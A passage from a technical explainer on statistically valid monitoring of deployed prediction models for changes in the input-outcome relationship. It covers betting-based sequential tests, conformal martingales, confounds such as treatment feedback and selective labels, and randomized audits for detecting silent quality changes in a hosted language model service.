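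For example, suppose a hospital has stored the records from both periods of the worked example, but doctors must read each chart to learn the outcome. They pull charts in random order, so each is equally likely to come from either period, and they want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The score is the probability of the patient's outcome if the risks changed from 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.05 and 0.70. For an ill patient with X = 1 from the second period, the score is 0.70, the average over both period labels is (0.50 + 0.70)/2 = 0.60, and the factor is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17.

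| Patient | Factor if from the first period | Factor if from the second period |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, stays well | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| X = 0, falls ill | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| X = 1, stays well | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| X = 1, falls ill | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Each row averages 1, so the bet is fair if H₀ is true. If the first three charts belong to an ill patient with X = 1 from the second period, an ill patient with X = 0 from the first, and a well patient with X = 1 from the second, the wealth becomes 1.17 × 1.33 × 0.75 = 1.17.

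If the risks changed this way, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0079 per chart, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 400 charts on average. A CRT with a fixed sample size and the same likelihood as its statistic needs about 390 charts for 80% power. The sequential test needs about the same number on average, but the number varies widely, so the hospital has to be prepared to read many more.

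Grünwald and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their test needed a larger maximum sample than the CRT for the same power, but its average sample was no larger. At the 5% level, it rejected a true H₀ in 4.4% of runs of up to 2,000 records, compared with 7.0% and 6.0% for two classical methods for planned interim looks.

As with the CRT, the best score is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs and the label. A wrong outcome model leaves the test valid but lowers the wealth's growth rate by at most the average KL divergence between the true and modelled outcome distributions. If this reduction exceeded 0.0079 in the example, the wealth could shrink despite a real change. Analysts usually don't know the new risks in advance, so they re-estimate the outcome model as records arrive, using only past records to bet on the next one.

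When there are many possible labels, the analyst can estimate the denominator by averaging the scores of random redraws, but the average has to include the real label's score. If it doesn't, the bet is unfair. For example, with a single redraw and possible scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the ratio of the real score to the redrawn one averages 1.03, so the expected wealth under H₀ would be about 17 after 100 such records.

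### Betting on prediction errors

Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022), in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*, developed a similar test, the e-CRT, which works with any predictive model. For each new record, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw one artificial label from p(R | X).
2. Predict the outcome twice, using the real label and then the artificial one, with an outcome model fitted to past records.
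3. Set a betting score W between −1 and 1, which is positive if the real label gave the smaller error and negative if the artificial one did.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vW, where v is the share of the wealth at stake.
5. Update the outcome model with the new record.

If H₀ is true, swapping the real and artificial labels only flips the sign of W, so W averages 0. The choice of v affects only the power. Betting everything (v = 1) can bankrupt the bettor on the first bad prediction. The e-CRT therefore spreads the starting wealth over all values of v from 0 to 1 and adds up the results, so the best values come to make up most of the total.

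When the two periods are equally likely, the artificial label matches the real label half the time, and the record then contributes nothing. Averaging W over several artificial labels wastes fewer records. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, which used continuous variables, averaging raised power by up to about 20 percentage points.

In another comparison, the e-CRT had more power at every sample size than ordinary CRTs run under an adaptive schedule for allocating the error budget, and it tended to reject earlier. Each CRT p-value required fitting 1,000 models, so the ordinary CRTs could be run at only 11 points in time. A CRT with a fixed sample size did better than the e-CRT with few records, but the two were comparable beyond about 1,000 records.

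### A wrong drift model has longer to do harm

Grünwald and colleagues give a bound on the harm from a wrong drift model. If a monitor stops after at most N records, the bound is the same as for a CRT on N records. A continuous monitor has no maximum number of records, so for a fixed drift model the bound eventually becomes uninformative.

Suppose the drift model puts the chance of the second period at 0.25 and 0.75 when the true values are 0.2 and 0.8. A bettor who ignored the outcomes and bet only on this error would reach a wealth of 20 after about 430 records on average, even though H₀ is true. A bettor using a score aimed at outcomes would gain much less from the error, especially if the score's outcome model adjusts well for the inputs.

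He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, designed a test for this situation. They use products of label and outcome residuals, like the doubly robust statistics described earlier, instead of drawing artificial labels. They scale the bets by the strength of the signal in past data, so that a weak signal does not lead to tiny bets. When the analyst had to estimate the label's distribution, the test gave far fewer excess false alarms than earlier sequential tests. But its exact guarantee requires knowing how the payoff behaves under H₀, which they approximate in practice with a normal distribution.

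### The clock is not random

All three tests assume that each record's period label is random given its inputs. This was true when doctors pulled charts in random order. In a live stream, the date determines the label, so it is known before the record arrives.

Suppose the second period has begun, and the drift model gives every patient a 50% chance of belonging to each period. A bettor who stakes everything on "second period" doubles their wealth with every record and passes 20 after five records, regardless of the patients' outcomes. Grünwald and colleagues allow the label's distribution to depend on past data, as long as the analyst knows that distribution. But the correct distribution here gives the actual period a probability of 1, so every redraw equals the real label, every factor is 1, and the test can never detect a change.

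The batch CRT avoids this problem because it doesn't use the records' arrival order. To bet on records one at a time, a team has to reintroduce randomness.

One way is for a company to keep a frozen copy of its old assistant and toss a coin for each question to decide whether the old or the current version answers it. The label is then the version, and its distribution is known exactly, so input drift can't cause false alarms. The company can send more questions to the version that seems better, provided it records the probabilities it used. An alarm means the two versions produce different outcomes for the same kind of question. The test can't detect a change that affects both equally, such as a new refund policy that makes both versions' answers wrong.

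A team can also compare new records with a stored reference batch by pairing each new record with an unused reference record and betting on which is new. Suppose both patients have X = 1, the reference patient stayed well and the new one fell ill. With the suspected risks of 0.50 before and 0.70 now, the probability of these outcomes is 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. If the ill patient were the reference one and the well patient the new one, it would be 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. The average is 0.25, so the wealth grows by a factor of 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. When the two patients have different inputs, the analyst weights the two arrangements using the drift model, as in the conditional permutation test. An alarm means that the current relationship differs from the one in the reference batch, which is what a monitoring team usually wants to know. The method uses up one reference record for every new one, and the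 drift model has to stay accurate as the inputs change.

The team could instead run a batch CRT each month against a fresh part of the reference batch and bet on the p-values. One suitable rule multiplies the wealth by 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Two months in a row with p = 0.01 give a wealth of 25 and raise an alarm, although neither p-value is below the split-budget threshold of 0.42%. The records have to be fresh because an unusual illness rate in a reused reference batch would push every month's p-value in the same direction.

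### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales also bet on p-values, but use one from each record. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposed using them to decide when to retrain a deployed model. The analyst scores each record, for example by the deployed model's error, and the p-value reflects the rank of the newest score among all the scores so far. If the records are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. The analyst multiplies the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 to bet on large p-values, −1 to bet on small ones and 0 to not bet. The analyst starts with a third of the wealth on each value of ε and moves a little of it between them at every step.

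Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched the test data to red wines. With a neural network's errors as the scores and an alarm threshold of 100, the alarm came a median of 55 wines after the switch. A version that used only the wines' properties took a median of 29. The null hypothesis is that nothing about the data has changed, so neither alarm shows whether the relationship between a wine's properties and its rating differs for red wines.

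In the worked example, suppose the deployed model's risk estimates are exactly right, at 0.1 and 0.5, and the score is the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome:

| Absolute error | First period | Second period, input drift only | First period, reweighted for input drift | Second period, outcome change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (X = 0, falls ill) | 8% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.5 (X = 1, either outcome) | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
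| 0.1 (X = 0, stays well) | 72% | 18% | 18% | 76% |

When the inputs drift, the scores change drastically. With a long first period for comparison, the wealth would pass 100 after about 30 patients, which is a false alarm if the team wants to detect outcome change.

The bettor's wealth also shrinks as long as nothing changes. In simulations without a change, Vovk and colleagues' bettor had a median wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million records. After only 10,000 records, wealth has already fallen by a factor of about 10¹⁷, which the bettor would have to win back before raising an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every record and adds up the bettors' wealth. Without a change, the total after n records averages n, so with a threshold of c, the first false alarm takes at least c records on average.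 This guarantee is weaker than Ville's because a false alarm will eventually happen, but a late change is no harder to detect than an early one.

### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adapted these methods to tolerate input drift. Their solution to the problem of the clock is to treat the newest position in the sequence as fixed and ask which record could have occupied it. Under H₀, an old record is a likelier candidate if its inputs are typical of current cases. Each old record therefore counts towards the p-value in proportion to

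w(X) = p(X | current period) / p(X | earlier periods)

These weights are another form of the drift model, as in the weighted tests described earlier, but here they apply to the old records instead of the new ones. In the worked example, they are 0.25 for X = 0 and 4 for X = 1. The reweighted first-period errors in the table exactly match those under input drift, so the p-values are uniform again and there is no reason for an alarm.

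The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with an ordinary conformal test martingale on the deployed model's errors, with equal weights.
2. Run a second one on the inputs alone. When its wealth passes a set level, stop adding records to the comparison set and start estimating w(X), using a classifier that learns to tell current inputs from old ones.
3. Bet on the weighted p-value of each new record.
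4. Raise an alarm when the wealth from step 3 passes a threshold c. If the inputs-only monitor has also detected a change, attribute the alarm to input drift too extreme to adapt to, and otherwise to outcome change.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c under the null hypothesis that the relationship is unchanged and the weights are correct. The theorem also requires that each record not depend on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. The first four versions of the paper left this condition out. Ordinary input drift satisfies it.

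The theorem covers only the first p-value after the adaptation begins, a larger gap that Prinster and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. After that, the test compares every new record with the same old ones, so a chance imbalance in the comparison set affects all later p-values. The guarantee also holds for later p-values if the analyst draws a new comparison set for each record, or in the limit of a very large set. With bets of this size, the average p-value has to move about 0.04 away from 0.5 before the wealth grows. In a comparison set of 1,000 equally weighted records, chance typically moves it by only about 0.01, so the gap probably does little harm in that case.

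The same property makes small outcome changes undetectable. In the last column of the table, the errors hardly differ from those in the first period, because patients with X = 1 have an error of 0.5 whether or not they fall ill. The average p-value rises only to 0.52, and the wealth would not grow no matter how many records arrived. The e-process with a good outcome model detected the same change after about 400 records. Scoring each record by how much more likely its outcome is under the suspected new risks would let the wealth grow, though slowly.

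In experiments on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild input drift after 500 of 3,000 test records. The unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. On photographs that grew brighter, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes but did for the most severe one. For outcome changes, they measured the detection delay in records, averaged over 200 runs. The tests in the first three rows below limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and those in the last two allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 records.

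| Method | Medical spending | Bike hire | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Unweighted conformal test martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Betting on how often prediction intervals miss | 475–537 | 603–608 | 803–813 |
| WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Change detection on interval misses | 111 | 154–157 | 188–193 |

WATCH therefore improves on the unweighted martingale by raising fewer unnecessary alarms, not by detecting changes faster. It detected changes three to five times as fast as the older betting method, but under the weaker guarantee the difference in speed was small for medical spending and absent for bike hire.

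The weights have to come from a good drift model. In a simulated example with input drift, WATCH raised a false alarm when the weights came from a logistic regression that could not separate old from new inputs, but not when they came from a neural network. The rule in step 4 can also misidentify the cause. If the inputs and the relationship both change, as they probably did in the kidney injury data, both monitors raise alarms and WATCH attributes the change to the inputs.

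### Monitoring calibration

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor whether a deployed model's predicted probabilities still match observed frequencies. The analyst first chooses a departure worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds, which would turn a predicted risk of 0.50 into 0.67. For each new outcome, the method divides the outcome's probability under the altered prediction by its probability under the original one, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. If the total falls below 0, it restarts from 0, so a long period without a change builds up no deficit.

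At every step, the analyst simulates thousands of outcomes from the deployed model's predictions and sets the alarm limit so that a calibrated model has a fixed chance, such as 0.5%, of setting off the alarm at that step. This procedure redraws outcomes instead of labels, using the deployed model as the outcome model. It needs no drift model, but its null hypothesis is that the deployed model is right, so input drift alone can raise an alarm if the model is imperfect.

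Franck and colleagues' case study has this feature. They trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes, then let both appear during monitoring. A picture of a bird shows an animal in both periods, so only the inputs have changed. The classifier still needs retraining, but a test of H₀ alone would give no reason to retrain it.

In their simulations with one outcome per time step, the alarm went off after 37 outcomes on average when the odds had doubled, and falsely after 225 to 234 when the model was calibrated. The 37-outcome delay is shorter than any reported for WATCH, but one false alarm every 230 or so records is also far more frequent than one per 20,000, and the changes were different. All these delays count only records whose outcomes are known, so if loans take six months to default, a lender has to wait six months on top of the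 time it takes for the necessary records to arrive.

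## What can make an alarm misleading or hide a real failure?

When a valid test rejects H₀, the operator has evidence that p(Y | X) changed for the inputs and outcomes in the records. But the operator wants to know whether the deployed model still works and what to do if it doesn't, and the test result can mislead them about both.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

Suppose an emergency department admits 20% of patients with certain recorded inputs if they don't have influenza and 50% if they do. Between summer and November, the share of these patients with influenza rises from 5% to 25%. Their admission rate rises from 21.5% to 27.5%, although influenza is no more dangerous than before and doctors follow the same rules. Because the recorded inputs X don't include influenza, p(Y | X) has changed and the test should reject. When Huang and colleagues tried MEND on Duke emergency records, which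 also don't include influenza, they found a change in November, and they suggest the influenza season as a possible reason.

This alarm is correct, because the deployed model doesn't have influenza as an input and now underestimates admissions. But a model refitted to the November records would overestimate them in spring. Adding influenza as an input would be better. Each patient's influenza test result would work well, but the regional case count is the same for everyone in a given week, so it would identify the period and leave the randomization test with no overlap between periods.

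Faulty data pipelines can also trigger misleading alarms. Suppose 20% of a streaming service's users are inactive, and 60% of inactive users cancel, compared with 10% of active users. A failed join between two tables then records half of the active users as inactive. The recorded inactive group now consists mostly of active users, so its cancellation rate falls from 60% to 27%, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

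Leest and colleagues simulated such a failure in a model that predicts cancellations. They estimated the model's current F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1, by reweighting old records to match the new inputs, which assumes that p(Y | X) is stable. The average error was 0.01 when users' behaviour changed. When the join failed, it was 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming that the score had not changed. A change in behaviour may require retraining, but a failed join requires repairing the pipeline. Retraining on the corrupted records would build the fault into the new model.

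Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, applied one hospital's readmission model to another hospital, and accuracy fell by 6.1%. Their method, SHIFT, identified the number of emergency visits as the best explanation for both the input drift and the outcome change. This led them to suspect that the variable was defined differently, and they found that the two hospitals did extract it differently. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found any group in which input drift caused a significant drop in accuracy.

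### Predictions that change outcomes

A deployed model can alter the outcomes it predicts. Suppose patients with X = 1 have a 50% risk of illness without preventive treatment and a 20% risk with it. As staff come to trust the model, they treat 80% of these patients instead of 20%. The added treatment lowers the illness rate from 44% to 26%, and the test rejects H₀ even though the disease itself has not changed.

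Treatment can also hide a change. If the untreated risk rises from 50% to 70% while staff increase the share they treat from 20% to 52%, the illness rate stays at 44%. If the inputs don't include treatment, no test of p(Y | X) can detect the rise.

One remedy is to test only untreated patients. If staff decide whom to treat using only the recorded inputs, the untreated patients with given inputs are a random sample of all patients with those inputs. The drift model must then describe untreated patients. In the first example, if equal numbers of patients with X = 1 arrive in each period, only 20% of those untreated come from the second period.

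In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a sequential monitor that tests whether, among untreated patients, the outcome still has the same relationship to the deployed model's predicted risk. They show that the monitor is valid if treatment depends only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts. It also remains valid if staff use unrecorded facts, such as how frail a patient looks, as long as the resulting gap in risk between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time, because the gap then cancels out when the monitor compares periods.

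Other simulations varied how much staff trusted the model. At the highest level of trust, staff treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This greatly delayed the alarm when the true risk changed most for high-risk patients, because few of those patients were left untreated. Trust made little difference when the risk changed just as much for low-risk patients. In another simulation, staff began to rely more on an unrecorded fact just as the risks changed, which violated the second condition and reduced power by 30%.

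Feng and colleagues applied the monitor to a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a false alarm rate of 20%. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and exposure to the virus may have affected patients' health. Because the monitor conditions on the predicted risk instead of all the inputs, the new mix of surgical patients could have caused the alarm without any change in p(Y | X).

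Another option is to choose some treatments at random. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared this with ordinary clinical data in simulations of a readmission model. Clinicians could schedule a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. The study compared three criteria, each with randomized and with ordinary data:

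- whether the model's positive and negative predictions were correct often enough on average
- whether they were correct often enough within chosen groups
- whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group

A seventh procedure, which ignored the effect of treatment, performed erratically. It was the fastest when the risk changed for all patients but among the slowest in some other settings. Its speed in the first case was mainly because deploying the model had already lowered the apparent accuracy of the model's positive predictions. Among the procedures that accounted for treatment, the third criterion consistently had the most power. Randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, whom clinicians would otherwise have chosen less often, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up.

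An untreated control group provides outcomes unaffected by treatment, but ethical, regulatory and clinical considerations can restrict its use (*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026). If they rule out randomization and staff treat nearly every high-risk patient, the records can't show whether the model's predictions for those patients are still accurate. Plotting the share of patients treated at each level of predicted risk would at least alert the team to the problem.

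### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

A bank observes repayment only on the loans it approves. If approval depends only on the inputs X, approved applicants with given inputs are a random sample of all applicants with those inputs, and the test remains valid if it uses a drift model for approved loans. But if the bank raises its minimum credit score from 600 to 650, it gets no new outcomes for scores in between, so the test can't detect a change in that range.

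The test can mislead when approval depends on something unrecorded. Suppose half of the applicants with the same recorded inputs have secure jobs and a 4% risk of default, and the other half have a 20% risk. The bank first approves everyone, so 12% default. Loan officers then start asking about jobs and approve only the secure half, so the default rate among approved applicants drops to 4%. The test rejects H₀ although the applicants are the same as before. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift in p(Y | X) caused by selection that systematically hides some outcomes.

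The bank can calculate the lowest and highest default rates that are possible given the missing outcomes. It now approves half of these applicants, and 4% of those it approves default. The rate for the whole group would be 2% if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 52% if all of them would have. The old rate of 12% is within this range, so the bank can't conclude from its records that applicants have changed. To narrow the range, the bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject.

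Retraining in response to such an alarm could make things worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* where every applicant would repay, but the lender's model cannot rate one group, 90% of applicants, higher than the other 10%. If the lender first approves only the 10% and retrains on their outcomes, the model rates the rejected group as poorly as its settings allow. With everyone's outcomes, it would rate the two groups equally. They propose setting upper and lower limits on the repayment rate of rejected applicants and training against the worst case within those limits. In a simulated lending application, this came close to the results of training on everyone's outcomes.

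Selection also distorts estimates of accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate lending models are for all applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that inferring the missing outcomes for training improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising estimated profit by about 8% when lenders used it to set approval rates.

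### Records that are not independent

Because the CRT redraws time labels independently, the redrawn statistics vary less than the real one if records come in clusters.

Suppose 100 patients visit a clinic in each of two periods, and each makes five visits. All have the same inputs, and nothing has changed between the periods. If a patient's outcome is the same at every visit, each period has only 100 independent outcomes, but the redraws scatter each patient's visits across both periods, which treats all 500 visits per period as independent. The observed difference in outcome rates then has a standard deviation √5 times that of the redrawn differences, and a two-sided test at the 5% level gives false alarms 38% of the time. If the correlation between a patient's outcomes is 0.2, the false alarm rate is still 14%.

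The analyst can avoid this by keeping one randomly chosen visit per patient. If each patient's visits all fall within one period, the analyst can instead redraw one period label per patient, using a drift model that predicts the period from the inputs of all that patient's visits.

Events that affect everyone in the same month are harder to handle. Suppose the admission rate for given inputs averages 20%, but staffing, weather and infections make it vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even without a lasting change, a test that compares two months rejects about 30% of the time with 1,000 records per month and about 70% of the time with 10,000. These rejections are technically correct, because p(Y | X, R) differs between the months, but they give no reason to retrain.

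To find a lasting change, the team has to compare the difference before and after a candidate date with the usual variation between months. Six months on each side provide only 12 observations, however many records each month contains. To account for seasonal patterns, the team can compare each month with the same month in earlier years. With less than a year of data, it can't distinguish a seasonal change from a permanent one.

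### Harmless changes and small groups

With enough records, the test detects changes too small to act on. If a risk rises from 50% to 51%, a comparison of 100,000 records from each period will detect it 99% of the time.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether the deployed model's average loss, such as its error rate, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the original loss from a fixed batch of labelled records, and a lower limit for the current loss that stays valid however often the team checks it. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' error rates, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

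A precise limit on the error rate requires many labeled records. With a standard bound, about 740 records put the upper limit 5 percentage points above the observed rate, but a 1-point margin takes about 18,400. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that are tighter when the losses vary little. Smaller increases in error also take longer to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method.

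The analyst could also use the deployed model's loss in place of Y in a CRT and choose a statistic that responds only to increases in error. For a fixed classifier and a yes-or-no outcome, the null hypothesis would still be that the input-outcome relationship hasn't changed at all, because the prediction and the error together determine the outcome. A rejection therefore wouldn't show that the increase in error exceeds any tolerance.

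Averages can also hide a serious problem. Singh and colleagues split a change in average loss into two parts. Let L₀(X) and L₁(X) be the expected loss for a case with inputs X in the old and new periods. Then:

change in loss = (average of L₀ over new cases − average of L₀ over old cases) + average of (L₁ − L₀) over new cases

The first part is due to input drift and the second to outcome change. In the worked example, input drift makes the first part 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24 and the second 0. Under outcome change, both parts are 0, even though the deployed classifier's error rate fell by 5 percentage points for patients with X = 0 and rose by 20 points for those with X = 1. These changes cancel out because four in five patients have X = 0.

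SHIFT looks for groups like the second one. The analyst chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance. SHIFT then uses half of the data to find a group whose loss seems to have risen by more than the tolerance, and tests that group on the other half. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each of two populations, the outcome change was confined to a subgroup. SHIFT detected it 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence. SHIFT controls false alarms only in large samples, and it relies on fitted models of the loss and the drift.

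Singh and colleagues also used SHIFT to decide what to retrain. A model of public health insurance coverage trained in Nebraska lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4% in a group that made up half of the Louisiana records. Updating the model only for the affected group gave a c-statistic of 0.748, while retraining it for everyone gave 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better.

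A CRT can search groups too, by using the largest standardized difference across all of them as its statistic and repeating the search on every redraw. Suppose there are 1,000 records per period, and the risk doubles from 20% to 40% in a group with 5% of the patients. A test of the overall illness rate detects this only 9% of the time. A test of that group alone detects it about 59% of the time, but searching 20 groups of the same size lowers this to about 23%. Naming the few most important groups in advance limits this loss of power.

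### What a test that finds nothing leaves open

Even if the test doesn't reject H₀, input drift alone may have badly reduced the deployed model's accuracy, as in the worked example. Retraining could not help there, but it can help when p(Y | X) is stable and the model never learned it properly. Suppose the model saw few patients with X = 1 in training and estimates their risk at 30% instead of 50%. When their share rises from 20% to 80%, the average underestimate across all patients grows from 4 to 16 percentage points.

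The test may also have too few labelled records. The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest change that a test would detect with a given power, usually 80%. Suppose the test compares illness rates between two periods with n patients each and a stable mix of inputs. If the rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the minimum detectable change at the two-sided 5% level is approximately

p₂ − p₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

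The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a starting rate of 18%, as in the worked example, this gives:

| Labelled records per period | Minimum detectable rise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 17 points, to 35% |
| 500 | 7 points, to 25% |
| 1,000 | 5 points, to 23% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points, to 19.5% |

With 100 records per period, the test would probably miss a rise in the illness rate by half, to 27%. If the team divides its 5% error budget among twelve monthly tests, the smallest detectable rise becomes about a third larger. Input drift as strong as in the worked example adds about another quarter, because it reduces overlap. Before monitoring starts, the team should calculate the smallest detectable rise and compare it with the smallest change it would act on.

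### What to run beside the test

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that teams should treat changes in the data and losses in performance as separate testing problems. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

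An operator who runs a CRT should therefore also test whether the deployed model's loss exceeds a tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. If either alarm would lead to action, each test should run at the 2.5% level to keep the overall false alarm rate below 5%. Both tests use the same recorded outcomes, so treatment and selective approval can distort both results. The operator should track treatment rates, approval rates and missing data separately, and check these first after any alarm.

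| CRT | Loss test | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The relationship has changed and the model has got worse | Rule out recording faults, then refit on records from after the change |
| Alarm | No alarm | The change is small, beneficial, confined to a small group, or cancels out across groups | Compare the loss in the most important groups |
| No alarm | Alarm | Input drift has brought more cases that are hard to predict or that the model handles badly | Refit on old and new records together and see whether the loss falls |
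| No alarm | No alarm | Nothing important has changed, or there are too few labels | Check the minimum detectable change |

In the third case, the old records are still useful for refitting because there is no sign that the relationship has changed. If a refitted model does no better on the new cases, those cases are probably harder to predict from the recorded inputs, and the operator needs better inputs or human review instead of more retraining.

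## Can the test detect silent changes in a language model service?

Many companies build products on a language model that another company runs. The provider can change the model, its standing instructions or its servers without telling anyone. If the product then gets worse, its makers can't easily tell whether the service has changed or their own users have started to ask harder questions.

Here the input X is the prompt, the text a user sends, and the provider's standing instructions count as part of the service. The outcome Y is the response or a grade for its quality, and R is the date or the version of the service that responded. Under H₀, the service responds to any given prompt as it did before. A team can test this passively, on the prompts its users send, or actively, by auditing the service with its own prompts.

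### Prompts that reveal their date

A prompt about an election result or a new software library must have been written after the election or the library's release, and users often paste in emails and error logs that contain dates. A classifier given whole prompts may therefore identify the month almost every time, which leaves little overlap between prompts from different months.

Suppose a team compares two months, and the drift model gives the right month a probability of 97% for every prompt. The average variance of the time label given the inputs, s² in the power formula of Katsevich and Ramdas, is then 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 50%. The test therefore needs almost nine times as many prompts to detect the same drop in quality. Deleting explicit dates from the text helps only a little, because the topics still differ between the months.

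### Replacing prompts with categories

The team can restore overlap by reducing each prompt to a summary C. This could be a task category, such as translation or debugging, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text). Users ask for help with debugging every month, so knowing the category barely helps predict the date. With 20 categories, the team can shuffle the dates within each one without a drift model.

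However, this changes the null hypothesis to

p(Y | C, R) = p(Y | C) for every period R

The summary here also replaces the inputs in the drift model, unlike in the distilled CRT, so the new null hypothesis can be false even when H₀ is true. Suppose the service solves 90% of easy debugging tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the share of hard tasks rises from 25% to 50%. The success rate for debugging then falls from 80% to 70%, although the service has not changed. With 500 debugging prompts from each month, the test rejects more than 95% of the time.

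If H₀ is true, the new null hypothesis is also true as long as either the mix of prompts within each category is stable or the category captures everything about a prompt that affects the outcome. An embedding captures more about a prompt than a category does, but it also retains the topic, which carries much of the information about the date. The most useful summary describes how hard the task is without revealing when the user sent the prompt.

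*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation into user complaints that its coding agent Codex had got worse. The Codex team found no single large cause, but it did find that a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. Its evaluations confirmed that performance falls as compactions accumulate within a session. Users had also connected more external tools over time. A test that conditioned only on the task category could have mistaken these trends for a change in the model, so C should include the number of compactions and the number of tools. If the team counts compaction as part of the service, it should leave the number of compactions out of C.

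Providers can sometimes avoid the problem of dates by comparing servers instead. The Codex team trained models to predict user retention from features including the hardware, the software version and the time of day. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the team removed them. If R is the type of machine and a provider's load balancer assigns requests to machines at random with known probabilities, then p(R | X) is known exactly. The test can then compare requests from the same hour, whose topics do not help predict R.

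### Assigning prompts to dates at random

Customers can't control the load balancer, but they can control when they send their own prompts. A twelve-week audit of a coding model could work as follows:

1. Collect 2,400 coding tasks, each with automated checks that a solution either passes or fails.
2. Put the tasks in random order and send 200 a week, each in a new session with the same settings.
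3. Store the responses and grade them all at the end.
4. For each of the 11 possible change dates, divide the difference in pass rates before and after by the standard error it would have without a change. Let S be the largest absolute value.
5. Reassign the tasks to weeks at random 999 times, keeping each task's result, and recompute S each time.

Every task has a 1 in 12 chance of going to each week, whatever its content, so the auditor knows p(R | X) by design. If H₀ is true, each task's result has the same distribution in any week. The real assignment is then one more random shuffle, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

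This holds for any grader, even an inaccurate one, as long as the grader does not change. The auditor therefore grades everything at the end. Grading in random order also protects against small changes in the grader while it is running.

Suppose the pass rate starts at 80%. Only about 5% of shuffles give an S above 2.7. If the service changes after week 6, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 6 percentage points. If it changes after week 11, only 200 responses follow the change, so the drop has to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection.

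Detecting smaller drops requires many more tasks. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% at a date fixed in advance, the auditor needs about 2,900 tasks before the date and 2,900 after it. Sending the same tasks both times requires fewer because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 70% of tasks pass every time and the rest pass one time in three, about 1,200 tasks are enough, each sent once before and once after. For each redraw, the auditor swaps the two dates of each task with probability one half.

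Repeating tasks has its own risks. The provider might answer the second request with a stored copy of the first response, or train a new model on the audit's prompts. If it trains on the prompts, the test could correctly detect a change that would not appear on other prompts.

### Silent changes to Claude

In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the responses of Anthropic's Claude models. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, dates the first bug from 5 August to 4 September. This bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and more from 29 August. Anthropic started investigating in early September, about four weeks after the bug began, and said users' reports helped isolate the causes.

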